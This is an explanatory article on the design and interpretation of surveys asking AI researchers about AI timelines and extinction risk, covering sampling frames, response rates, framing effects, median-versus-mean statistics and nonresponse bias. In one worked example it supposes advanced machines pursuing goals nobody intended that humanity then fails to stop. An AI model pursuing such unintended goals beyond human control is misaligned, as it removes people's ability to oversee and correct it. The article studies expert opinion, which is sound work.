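# How surveys of AI researchers about risk and timelines are designed and read

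## What these surveys ask and what their figures mean

In surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, respondents estimate when machines will reach certain abilities and how likely various outcomes are, from great prosperity to human extinction. A much-quoted series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported that in the 2023 round, depending on how the question was worded, "between 38% and 51% of respondents" saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would end in human extinction or something comparably bad.

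That finding contains two kinds of percentage. The 10% is a probability, the kind of number a respondent gives as an answer. The 38% and the 51% are shares of respondents. Confusing the two leads to misreadings such as "researchers think there is a 38% chance of extinction" or "10% of researchers expect extinction".

The surveyors had to make several decisions before they could report any such range. They had to settle whom to write to, and they chose every author from six publication venues whose contact details they could find. A list of this kind is a sampling frame. It matters a good deal who is on it: when the organisers of a public event at Harvard University put an adapted version of one ESPAI question to their self-selected audience, the average answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).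 (The Harvard question also differed a little in wording and format, and came more than two years later.)

In 2023, 2,778 people answered the survey, a response rate of 15%. The response rate is the number who answered divided by the number whose invitation could have reached them. If the other 85% hold different views, the results suffer from nonresponse bias. To limit this bias, the surveyors paid respondents and kept the invitation vague about the topic.

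Question allocation determines which respondents see which questions. All respondents were asked to divide 100% among five long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each was also randomly assigned one of three questions that dealt with extinction more directly. These three are wording variants, which are versions of one question given to different random groups. The five-way question produced the 38% figure, and the three direct ones produced 47%, 51% and 41%. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about.

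All three direct questions also ask about either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity ("extinction-level outcome" for short). A respondent who gives 10% may have had mostly disempowerment in mind.

Last, an honest headline could give quite different figures depending on the cut-off chosen. On the five-way question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, while 58% gave it at least 5%.

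### Who runs the surveys, and why

Müller and Bostrom (2016) conducted one of the earlier surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, to find out how expert opinion was distributed. Some people feared that very capable machines would arrive within decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the idea or took it for science fiction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods gives a more pointed motive. People have often assumed, or said outright, that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to humanity's existence, and the public could take comfort from that if it were true.

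Quotations from individual researchers don't show how common their views are. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. His remark helped prompt the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), whose summary attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", in the plural. Collecting more quotations is of limited help if the people quoted aren't representative. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about a half. Palisade acknowledges in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that its interviewers went through their own contacts and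 that mostly people with something to say agreed. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Other surveyors care more about the forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a fixed group of people who answer questions repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, with the general public for comparison.

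*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between them. Its stated purpose is to advise policymakers. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is terrible but far short of extinction. A reader who remembers only the "10%" from this study and the "10%" from ESPAI may wrongly think they refer to the same outcome.

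Funding is another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, and both also support work on the dangers of AI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders have better evidence than this assurance, because Grace and colleagues published the anonymised answers and the full set of questions.

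The four rounds differ a great deal in size.

| Year of survey | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 |
| 2022 | 738 |
| 2023 | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 1,580 |

Nearly all the questions in 2023 repeated those of the two earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In December 2024, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed those from people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out only in September 2026.

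### Evidence of belief and evidence of the future

An answer of "5%" is evidence of what a researcher believes. It may also be evidence of what will happen, and the two uses need separate justifications.

To learn what researchers believe, a survey needs a representative sample and honest answers. For example, a finding that more than a third of researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance would refute the claim that hardly anyone in the field takes it seriously, even if those researchers are all wrong about the risk. Using the same answers as a forecast also requires assuming that researchers' guesses tend to be accurate, and the evidence for that is weak.

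ESPAI's two questions about when machines will match people at everything illustrate much of the difficulty in interpreting these surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, or very nearly. Yet the 2023 answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

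Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL dates are about 70 years apart. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs. Perhaps these differences explain some of the gap, but they seem too small to explain all of it. If the two definitions describe the same event, at most one of the dates can be close. For every question about dates, the surveyors also either gave a year and asked for a probability (fixed-years) or gave a probability and asked for a year (fixed-probabilities), and this choice also affects the answers.

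Experts have often been poor at forecasting their own subjects, and ESPAI's respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be some way off. Grace and colleagues acknowledge these reasons for doubt but still think the forecasts are useful, because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. AI Impacts adds that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government that speeds up a technology or regulates it tightly is relying on some estimate of the benefits and harms, even if it hasn't written that estimate down.

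The point about governments seems right, but the point about averages is only partly right. Averaging cancels people's independent errors but not the errors they share. A question that biases everyone's answers in the same direction creates a shared error, so surveying four times as many people would not have closed the gap between 2047 and 2116.

Some forecasts can be checked within a year. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of that year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and 3 from the public. Anyone can check those answers in January. Nobody can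 check a 5% chance of extinction that way, because forecasters who said 5% and those who said 0.01% both expected humanity to survive.

Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought, the top answer, to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some of the others may have formed their opinions while answering the survey, which casts doubt on the claim that researchers believe any exact figure. The finding that many researchers do not dismiss the danger is more secure, because four differently worded questions produced similar answers.

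### Median, mean and threshold share

Suppose that seven researchers give the probability of an extinction-level outcome as 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%.

The same seven answers can be correctly summarized as 5%, 20% or 43%, depending on the statistic used. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 141 divided by 7, or about 20%. The threshold share is the percentage of respondents who give at least a stated probability. With a threshold of 10%, it is three out of seven, or 43%.

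The mean, the median and the threshold share respond to different changes in the answers. If the person at 90% lowers their answer to 40%, the mean falls to 13% and the other two figures stay the same. If instead one of the people at 5% raises their answer to 10%, the mean rises by less than a point, but the median doubles to 10% and the threshold share rises to 57%. A median can therefore look steady for years and then jump because a few people near the middle moved from one round number to the next.

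The exact wording of a threshold matters, since "more than 10%" would include only two of the seven. Grace and colleagues use both "at least" and "greater than" for their 2023 shares, but the median shows that "at least" is correct. The question with the 51% share had a median of 10%, and if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

Real answers are lopsided in the same way as the invented ones. The most general of the three direct questions in 2023 drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and compared their answers with the researchers'. The 10% in its title is above the researchers' median but below their mean, so whether the researchers seem more or less worried than the models depends on which figure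 is used. A fair comparison needs the same statistic for both groups.

"Median" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion over dates. To get 2047, Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's answers into a curve of rising probability over time, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is the median of the averaged distribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes it as "a median estimate", which a reader could easily mistake for the middle respondent's answer.

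### Sampling error

Had a different set of researchers happened to answer, the figures would have come out slightly differently. Sampling error is the gap between a sample's figure and the figure for the whole group that arises because chance picked the sample. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, its typical size, the standard error, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

In about 95 of 100 samples, the share lands within two standard errors of the true one.

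On the most general direct question, 47% of 1,321 respondents gave at least 10%. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the margin is a little under 3 points either way. In a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, 22.3%, or 23 people, said that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as able as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks) already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The standard error for that poll is 4.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents.

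The formula also helps distinguish a framing effect from chance. Among the direct questions, the highest share was 51% (661 respondents) and the lowest was 41% (655 respondents), each with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.7 points. The 10-point gap is more than three and a half times that, so the wording almost certainly affected the answers.

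A small sampling error does not mean that respondents agree. Grace and colleagues give this warning with their chart of HLMI forecasts, where the band of uncertainty around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged. The formula for sampling error also assumes random selection, so it does not cover every way in which a sample can mislead. ESPAI randomly assigned which of the three direct questions each respondent saw, but the invited researchers chose whether to reply.

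## Choosing whom to invite

Almost every survey of "AI researchers" defines the term differently. In ESPAI, it means people who recently published at certain leading venues. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, it means people who have written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech, those papers included preprints, which authors post online before reviewers have approved them. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, "AI experts" had to live in the United States.

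A survey of doctors can draw its sample from the medical register. There is no register of AI researchers, so a survey of them has to use some other sign of expertise, such as a published paper, a conference talk, membership of a society or another expert's recommendation. That choice determines whose views the result describes. If it selects the wrong group, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that group's opinion.

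### Authors at named venues

ESPAI uses published papers to choose whom to invite. For the 2016 round, whose results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the surveyors invited everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two big machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In this field conferences matter more than journals, and reviewers vet the papers. In 2022 the surveyors invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences. Inviting a random half makes the results less precise but doesn't bias the sample towards any opinion.

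In 2023 Grace and colleagues went back to inviting every author and added four venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). They started with about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. The other 1,700 or so people belonged to the intended population but could not be invited.

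| Round | Venues | Year of the papers | Authors invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2015 | All with a known address |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2021 | A random half |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2022 | All with a known address |
| 2024 | The same six | 2023 | All with a known address |

AI Impacts prefers this method to judging expertise case by case or letting a survey spread from person to person. The rule can be stated in one sentence, so an outsider could rebuild the list, and the surveyors can't leave out people whose views they dislike.

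The rule is crude, though. It treats a student who ran some of the experiments for one paper the same as a laboratory head with ten, and it excludes distinguished researchers who published nothing at these venues that year. Choosing the venues also takes judgement. The six do not include the main specialist conferences for computer vision, robotics or natural language processing, although many people in those fields also publish at the six.

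Changing the list of venues between rounds can also shift the results without anyone changing their mind. The year by which the averaged forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. Part of that 13-year drop would have come from the new list if authors at the four added venues expected HLMI much sooner than those at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found that their opinions were similar, and AI Impacts reports the same for the answers on existential risk. The new venues are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop. But all six venues publish similar technical work, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who publish at none of them.

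The mix of people invited can affect a survey's results even when the venues stay the same. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Suppose, for illustration, that one group expects HLMI in 2040 on average and the other in 2060. A sample split evenly between them would average 2050, but if the first group grew to three quarters of the sample, the average would fall to 2045. A reader who saw only the two averages would conclude that researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, even if none of them had changed their answer.

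### The people invited by mistake in 2024

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round. The addresses were supposed to belong to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, but some did not, so only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies entered the analysis.

The 472 discarded replies were 23% of the total. If people outside the intended population answered at the same rate as everyone else, about 4,600 of the 19,874 addresses belonged to them.

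Removing people who weren't authors at the six venues was the right decision, since a result that includes them no longer describes those authors. Readers should want to know whether any exclusion depended on the answers people gave. Checking names against a list of papers doesn't depend on the answers, but dropping people because their forecasts look silly would let the surveyors shape the result, even without meaning to.

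Keeping the 472 would probably have had a modest effect. Suppose that half of the 1,580 gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance and that only 30% of the 472 did. The share among all 2,052 would then be about 45%, less than five points below the share among the 1,580 alone.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its survey round as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but that description fits the earlier 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

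### A wider search of the literature

Surveyors can also invite authors from across the AI literature, far beyond a few elite venues, as O'Donovan and colleagues did for a survey they published in 2025. AI Impacts describes that survey as 53% larger than its own 2023 round, or about 4,250 respondents, with a response rate of 4%. Those figures imply more than 100,000 invitations, at least five times as many as ESPAI sent.

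A list that long can include people whom ESPAI would never reach, such as engineers and medical scientists who use machine learning in their own subjects. They belong on the list if "AI researchers" means everyone who does research with AI, but it is hard to decide where to stop. A hospital statistician who once trained a neural network on X-rays may or may not count, depending on the surveyors' search terms. A reader who doesn't know those terms can't tell whom the percentages describe.

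Portfolio reports, apparently from this survey, that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% or more of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. These results look hard to reconcile, but Portfolio points out that the samples and methods differ, and that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about something else from day to day. That seems right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still answer an open question with "misinformation" because it is already happening.

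Both the invitation lists and the questions differ, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the contrast comes from each. A surveyor would have to ask both populations the same question to find out.

AI Impacts criticizes the O'Donovan survey for its low response rate. It also objects that the surveyors selected the population themselves in a way that wasn't transparent, that they don't appear to report efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts runs the rival survey and has an interest in the comparison, but its complaint about transparency is serious, because if outsiders can't reconstruct the sampling frame, they can't be sure what any of the results mean. The complaint about exclusions is weaker now, because AI Impacts later published its own 2024 results after excluding 23% of replies. The reason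 for excluding replies matters more than the share, though, and AI Impacts has at least given its reason.

### Attendees, members and people chosen by hand

Before ESPAI, researchers often surveyed groups they could easily reach. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of those invited, 170 responded.

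"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" asked four groups how likely it was that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad" (an existential catastrophe). The average answer was 24% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most-cited authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The high figure from the general-intelligence conferences isn't surprising, because people who travel to them presumably already think the subject is important.

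The combined average was 18%, but 72 of the 170 answers came from the general-intelligence conferences and only 29 from the most-cited authors. If each group had counted equally, the average would have been 14%. Neither figure estimates the view of "AI experts" in general, because the four groups combined are not a fair sample of any wider population. The separate figures for each group are more informative than the combined average.

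Pew's 2024 survey used conferences more systematically. According to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, its experts were authors or presenters at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 whose work or research relates to AI. Of these, 73% thought that AI would be beneficial for jobs, against 23% of American adults. PC Gamer was unimpressed and compared the experts to people who might attend a trade show of the chipmaker Nvidia. This is a little unfair, because attending a conference was not enough to qualify. But the comparison does point to a difference from ESPAI, since someone who presents a product at an industry event can be an expert by Pew's definition, while ESPAI requires a paper at one of its venues. ESPAI, however, does not restrict where its researchers live.

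Other surveyors choose individuals. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is an interview study about whether AI systems could speed up their own development. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through relevant conference workshops. They found the other ten through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further people to ask.

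Snowball sampling that begins with a worried researcher may never reach an unworried one, because people mostly know others who think as they do. The interviewers tried to counter this by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. But they also used connections from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains people for research on AI safety, so the final group may still lean towards those who take the dangers seriously. Searching for "intelligence explosion" has a similar effect because it misses researchers who think the idea too silly to mention, though the interviewers did contact published critics as well as defenders.

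An unrepresentative sample matters less in an interview study than in a poll. Twenty-five people who have thought hard about a question can supply the main arguments on each side, but their answers can't establish what share of the field accepts each argument. Reporting that "60% of those interviewed" hold a view would suggest that the figure describes the whole field. The same caution applies to the ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which recruited its 272 experts through four channels, including snowballing and self-nomination.

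### Who is missing

Frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems, have been publishing less and less at the venues where ESPAI finds people to invite. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers think people at these companies are therefore probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. The same invitation rule now picks out a different population.

A survey that misses frontier staff, the people building the most advanced AI systems, can be nearly right about the whole field and still be far off about frontier staff. Suppose they make up 10% of all AI researchers, that 80% of them give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, and that 50% of other researchers do. A survey that misses frontier staff completely would find 50%, when the true share for the field is 53%. But a reader who took the 50% as the opinion of frontier staff would be wrong by 30 percentage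 points. Frontier staff also see new systems before outsiders do, so they may have better grounds for forecasting dates, at least over the next year or two.

The 80% figure is made up, and nobody seems to have a reliable one to replace it, though there is a growing number of public statements. In The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". According to the Los Angeles Times, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030.

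Coxon worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and presumably knows what his colleagues say informally, but he didn't survey them. Staff who are content with their employer have little reason to record a warning, while some who are worried may keep quiet to protect their jobs. The public statements could therefore make frontier staff look either more or less worried than they are.

ESPAI's list also includes few people who study forecasting or how technology affects economies, governments and wars. An economist who has studied automation for twenty years gets an invitation only if she has also published a paper at one of the six venues.

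### Are technical authors good judges of risk?

Grace and colleagues argue for surveying researchers who publish technical work because they know the technology and have watched it develop, which puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. Grace and colleagues also caution that these researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

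Those non-technical factors can change an estimate of risk considerably. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that machines far more capable than people will be built this century, a 40% chance that such machines would pursue goals nobody intended, and a 25% chance that humanity would then fail to stop them. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. Training in machine learning helps in estimating the first number and, to some extent, the second. The third depends largely on what governments, companies and armies would do. Raising it from 25% to 50% doubles the chance of catastrophe to 10%, and the researcher can't use technical skill to judge which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

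Another objection is that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns. People seldom devote a career to a technology they expect to fail, so the forecast dates could easily be too early. The effect on risk estimates is harder to guess, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has more to hope for and more to fear. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

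Self-interest may also affect how researchers answer. PC Gamer says of the experts who expect AI to be good for jobs that "they would say that, wouldn't they?" By the same reasoning, we would expect AI researchers to play down the chance of extinction, since public fear could bring regulation and reduce their funding. Many report a substantial risk anyway, which makes them somewhat more believable. Sceptics may answer that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. The company researchers quoted in The Standard insist that their concerns are sincere and not marketing, but they would have reason to say so either way. The marketing theory isn't very plausible for the many ESPAI respondents who work at universities and have no product to sell.

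The commentator Richard Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a layperson can usually trust experts when they agree. But in the 2024 round, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A reader replied below the article that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because in either case we would want to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

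The reader has a point when the decision is whether to do anything at all. The point is weaker when precautions have serious downsides, because a measure that delays useful medicines by ten years might be justified at 17% but not at 2%. Hanania is right that the answers don't supply an agreed number. But disagreement this wide is also evidence against anyone who claims that experts agree disaster is certain, or that they agree there is nothing to worry about.

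Technical authors may be doubtful judges, but the other groups a survey could invite have limits too. Forecasters with good records earned them mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence. Economists and political scientists know more about how societies respond to a new technology but less about what the technology will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids choosing a single group by putting the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, so readers can see how much an answer depends on who gives it.

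## Getting people to answer and checking who did not

A survey describes only the people who reply, and roughly six out of seven researchers invited to the 2023 round of ESPAI did not reply. AI Impacts and its collaborators tried to persuade more people to answer, and looked for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

### The 2023 fieldwork

The surveyors announced the survey before sending it, writing to a pilot group of about 2,000 addresses on 5 October 2023 and to everyone else on 10 October. The announcement invited questions, and the surveyors discussed concerns with researchers who replied. Advance notice helps people see that a survey is genuine, which matters when it comes from strangers offering payment.

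The invitation followed on 11 October for the pilot group and on 15 October for the rest. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This made it harder for people to join or avoid the survey because of their views on extinction. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the emails linked to earlier rounds and included some of the surveyors' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages didn't give extinction much prominence. The summary of the 2016 paper, for example, is entirely about dates.

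Most recipients then got four reminders, on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October, and the pilot group got five. The survey closed on 24 October, so most people had nine days to answer. Reminders may have roughly doubled the response rate in 2022. According to AI Impacts, 8–9% of people responded to trial invitations that year, and about 17% responded after several reminders.

Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed. There were 2,778 responses from the other 18,459, which gives the rate of 15%. It would be 14% if all 20,066 addresses were counted, and 13% if the roughly 21,800 names on the original list were. Some of the 18,459 addresses may belong to accounts that their owners abandoned after leaving a university, so the rate among people who read the invitation was probably higher than 15%.

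### What the $50 was for

In the pilot, Grace and colleagues tested whether money would help by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses (about 1,000 people) and nothing to another 5%. They report "substantially higher response rates" in the group offered money but give neither rate, so another surveyor can't judge whether the effect would justify the cost. After the pilot, they offered the reward to everyone, including the people who had at first been offered nothing.

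The survey took an estimated median of 16 minutes, so the $50 reward worked out at almost $190 an hour. If all 2,778 respondents had claimed it, the total would have been $138,900. AI Impacts puts the amount at roughly $100,000, sent to about 2,000 people.

Paying respondents can reduce bias as well as increase the number of responses. Without payment, the main reward for answering a survey is the chance to give an opinion, which appeals most to people who already have one. Fifty dollars is worth about the same to researchers who are worried about AI as to those who aren't. But it is worth less to someone on a company salary than to a doctoral student, so payment may reduce one bias while increasing another.

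A pilot of this size is large enough to show that payment raises the response rate, but too small to show a modest change in the answers. Suppose each group had 920 working addresses, and 15% of the paid group and 8% of the unpaid group answered. That would give 138 and 74 people. The standard error of the difference between the shares of each group giving a particular answer would be about 7 percentage points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

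### Three kinds of loss

Some people never opened the survey, some opened it and left, and some answered part of it. Grace and colleagues report enough figures to account for all 18,459 working addresses.

| What happened | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82.3% |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 2.7% |
| Answered something but did not finish | 128 | 0.7% |
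| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

Few respondents in 2023 can have quit or skipped questions when they met talk of extinction, although critics have sometimes suggested that respondents did so. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could fully take over the job of AI researcher, got answers from 90%. Nobody skipped the five-way question about the long-run effects of HLMI, probably because the software required an answer.

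AI Impacts calculates how dropout could affect the median in the worst case, where the least concerned people leave. If 100 people start the survey and the five least concerned leave before the end, the person in the middle of the original 100 is about 45th among the 95 who remain, or at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If the least concerned 5% of the remainder then skip the direct extinction question, the true median for that question is at about the 45th percentile. AI Impacts finds that the recorded answer at both percentiles is still 5%. This isn't surprising, because about a fifth of respondents gave the worst outcome on the five-way question a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, and many of them presumably answered exactly 5%.

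The calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. The five-way question has 2,704 answers, and 57.8% of them, or about 1,563, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In the worst case, all of the other 566 people who opened the survey would have given less than 5%. The share would then fall to 1,563 out of 3,270, or 48%, and the median would drop just below 5%. But if just 13% of those 566 people would have given 5% or more, the median would stay at 5%. The 492 who answered nothing could also see no more than three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction, so many of them probably left for a reason other than their views on extinction.

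Dropout is a minor problem in the 2023 survey but a bigger concern in the 2022 one, which only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. If the 27% who dropped out were the least concerned, the true median for a question at the end of the survey would be at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers, which could well be below 5%.

AI Impacts also argues that if dislike of the subject had led people to refuse the invitation, more respondents would have quit when they reached the questions about it. This argument has some merit, but the low dropout rate is weak evidence about the 15,189 people who never opened the survey. A person who has already spent ten minutes on a survey has a good reason to finish and collect $50, even if the last questions seem foolish. Someone who guesses the subject in advance and deletes the email has put in much less effort.

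### Is 15 per cent a low response rate?

Grace and colleagues compare their response rate with a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median of 26% across 199 surveys. Surveys with larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and about 10% could be expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Hamilton's analysis was twenty years old by 2023, and people's email habits have changed. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also compare their rate with the 15.7% from a survey of life scientists.

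Other surveys of AI researchers make a closer comparison.

| Survey | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 (computational linguists) | 327 of 6,323 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | 4% |

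The 2024 round of ESPAI had a response rate of about 10%, counting replies from people invited by mistake. The rate is somewhat higher if bounced emails are left out.

By these standards 15% is ordinary for a long list of busy people. But an ordinary rate may still leave a large bias, and the survey at the top of the table drew many of its answers from conferences on artificial general intelligence. What matters is the response rate together with the difference between those who answer and those who don't. If *r* is the response rate, *p*ᵣ the share of respondents who hold some view and *p*ₙ the share of non-respondents who hold it, then

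bias = (1 − *r*) × (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₙ)

If the response rate is 60% and respondents differ from nonrespondents by 20 points, the survey is off by 8 points. If the rate is 15% and the difference is 5 points, it is off by a little over 4. A lower response rate increases the error caused by a given difference, but it doesn't show that the two groups differ.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

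Of the respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents were 15% of the people the survey could reach, so those with this view make up 0.15 × 57.8%, or about 9%, of the whole group. The share among everyone could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, to about 94% (9% plus the 85% who didn't respond), if all of them would have. The answers alone can't narrow this range.

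This range is more than twenty times as wide as the sampling margin of about 2 points either way, so a newspaper that prints only that margin leaves out the larger uncertainty.

Some conclusions hold almost regardless of what non-respondents think. When 58% of respondents hold a view, the share among everyone surveyed can be below 10% only if fewer than 2% of non-respondents hold it. The two groups are very unlikely to differ that much. The claim that hardly anyone in the field takes the danger seriously therefore fails even if worried researchers were much more likely to reply.

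The claim that *most* researchers give at least 5% is much less robust to non-response. It is false if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents give at least 5%, which is only 9 points below the share among respondents. The 5% median on the five-way question depends on the same condition.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

A critic in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nonresponse probably biased the results. According to the critic, many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have given different answers if they had. The critic also thinks that such a loaded subject makes this kind of bias especially likely.

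The size of the effect depends on how much more often worried people answer. Here, "worried" people are those who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among respondents, 57.8% are worried. The table shows what the true share of worried people would be if they were more likely to answer than others.

| Worried people's response rate, relative to others' | True share of worried people |
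|---|---|
| The same | 58% |
| 1.37 times as high | 50% |
| 2 times as high | 41% |
| 3 times as high | 31% |

The second row matters most. A ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 17% of worried people answered, compared with about 13% of the others, which doesn't seem like an unusually large difference.

The usual reply is that the invitation was too vague for most people to decide whether to answer based on their opinion about risk. This is persuasive against a ratio of 3 but less so against 1.37, because people could tell from the invitation that the survey was about the future of AI, and those interested in the subject may also be more inclined to expect dramatic outcomes, good or bad.

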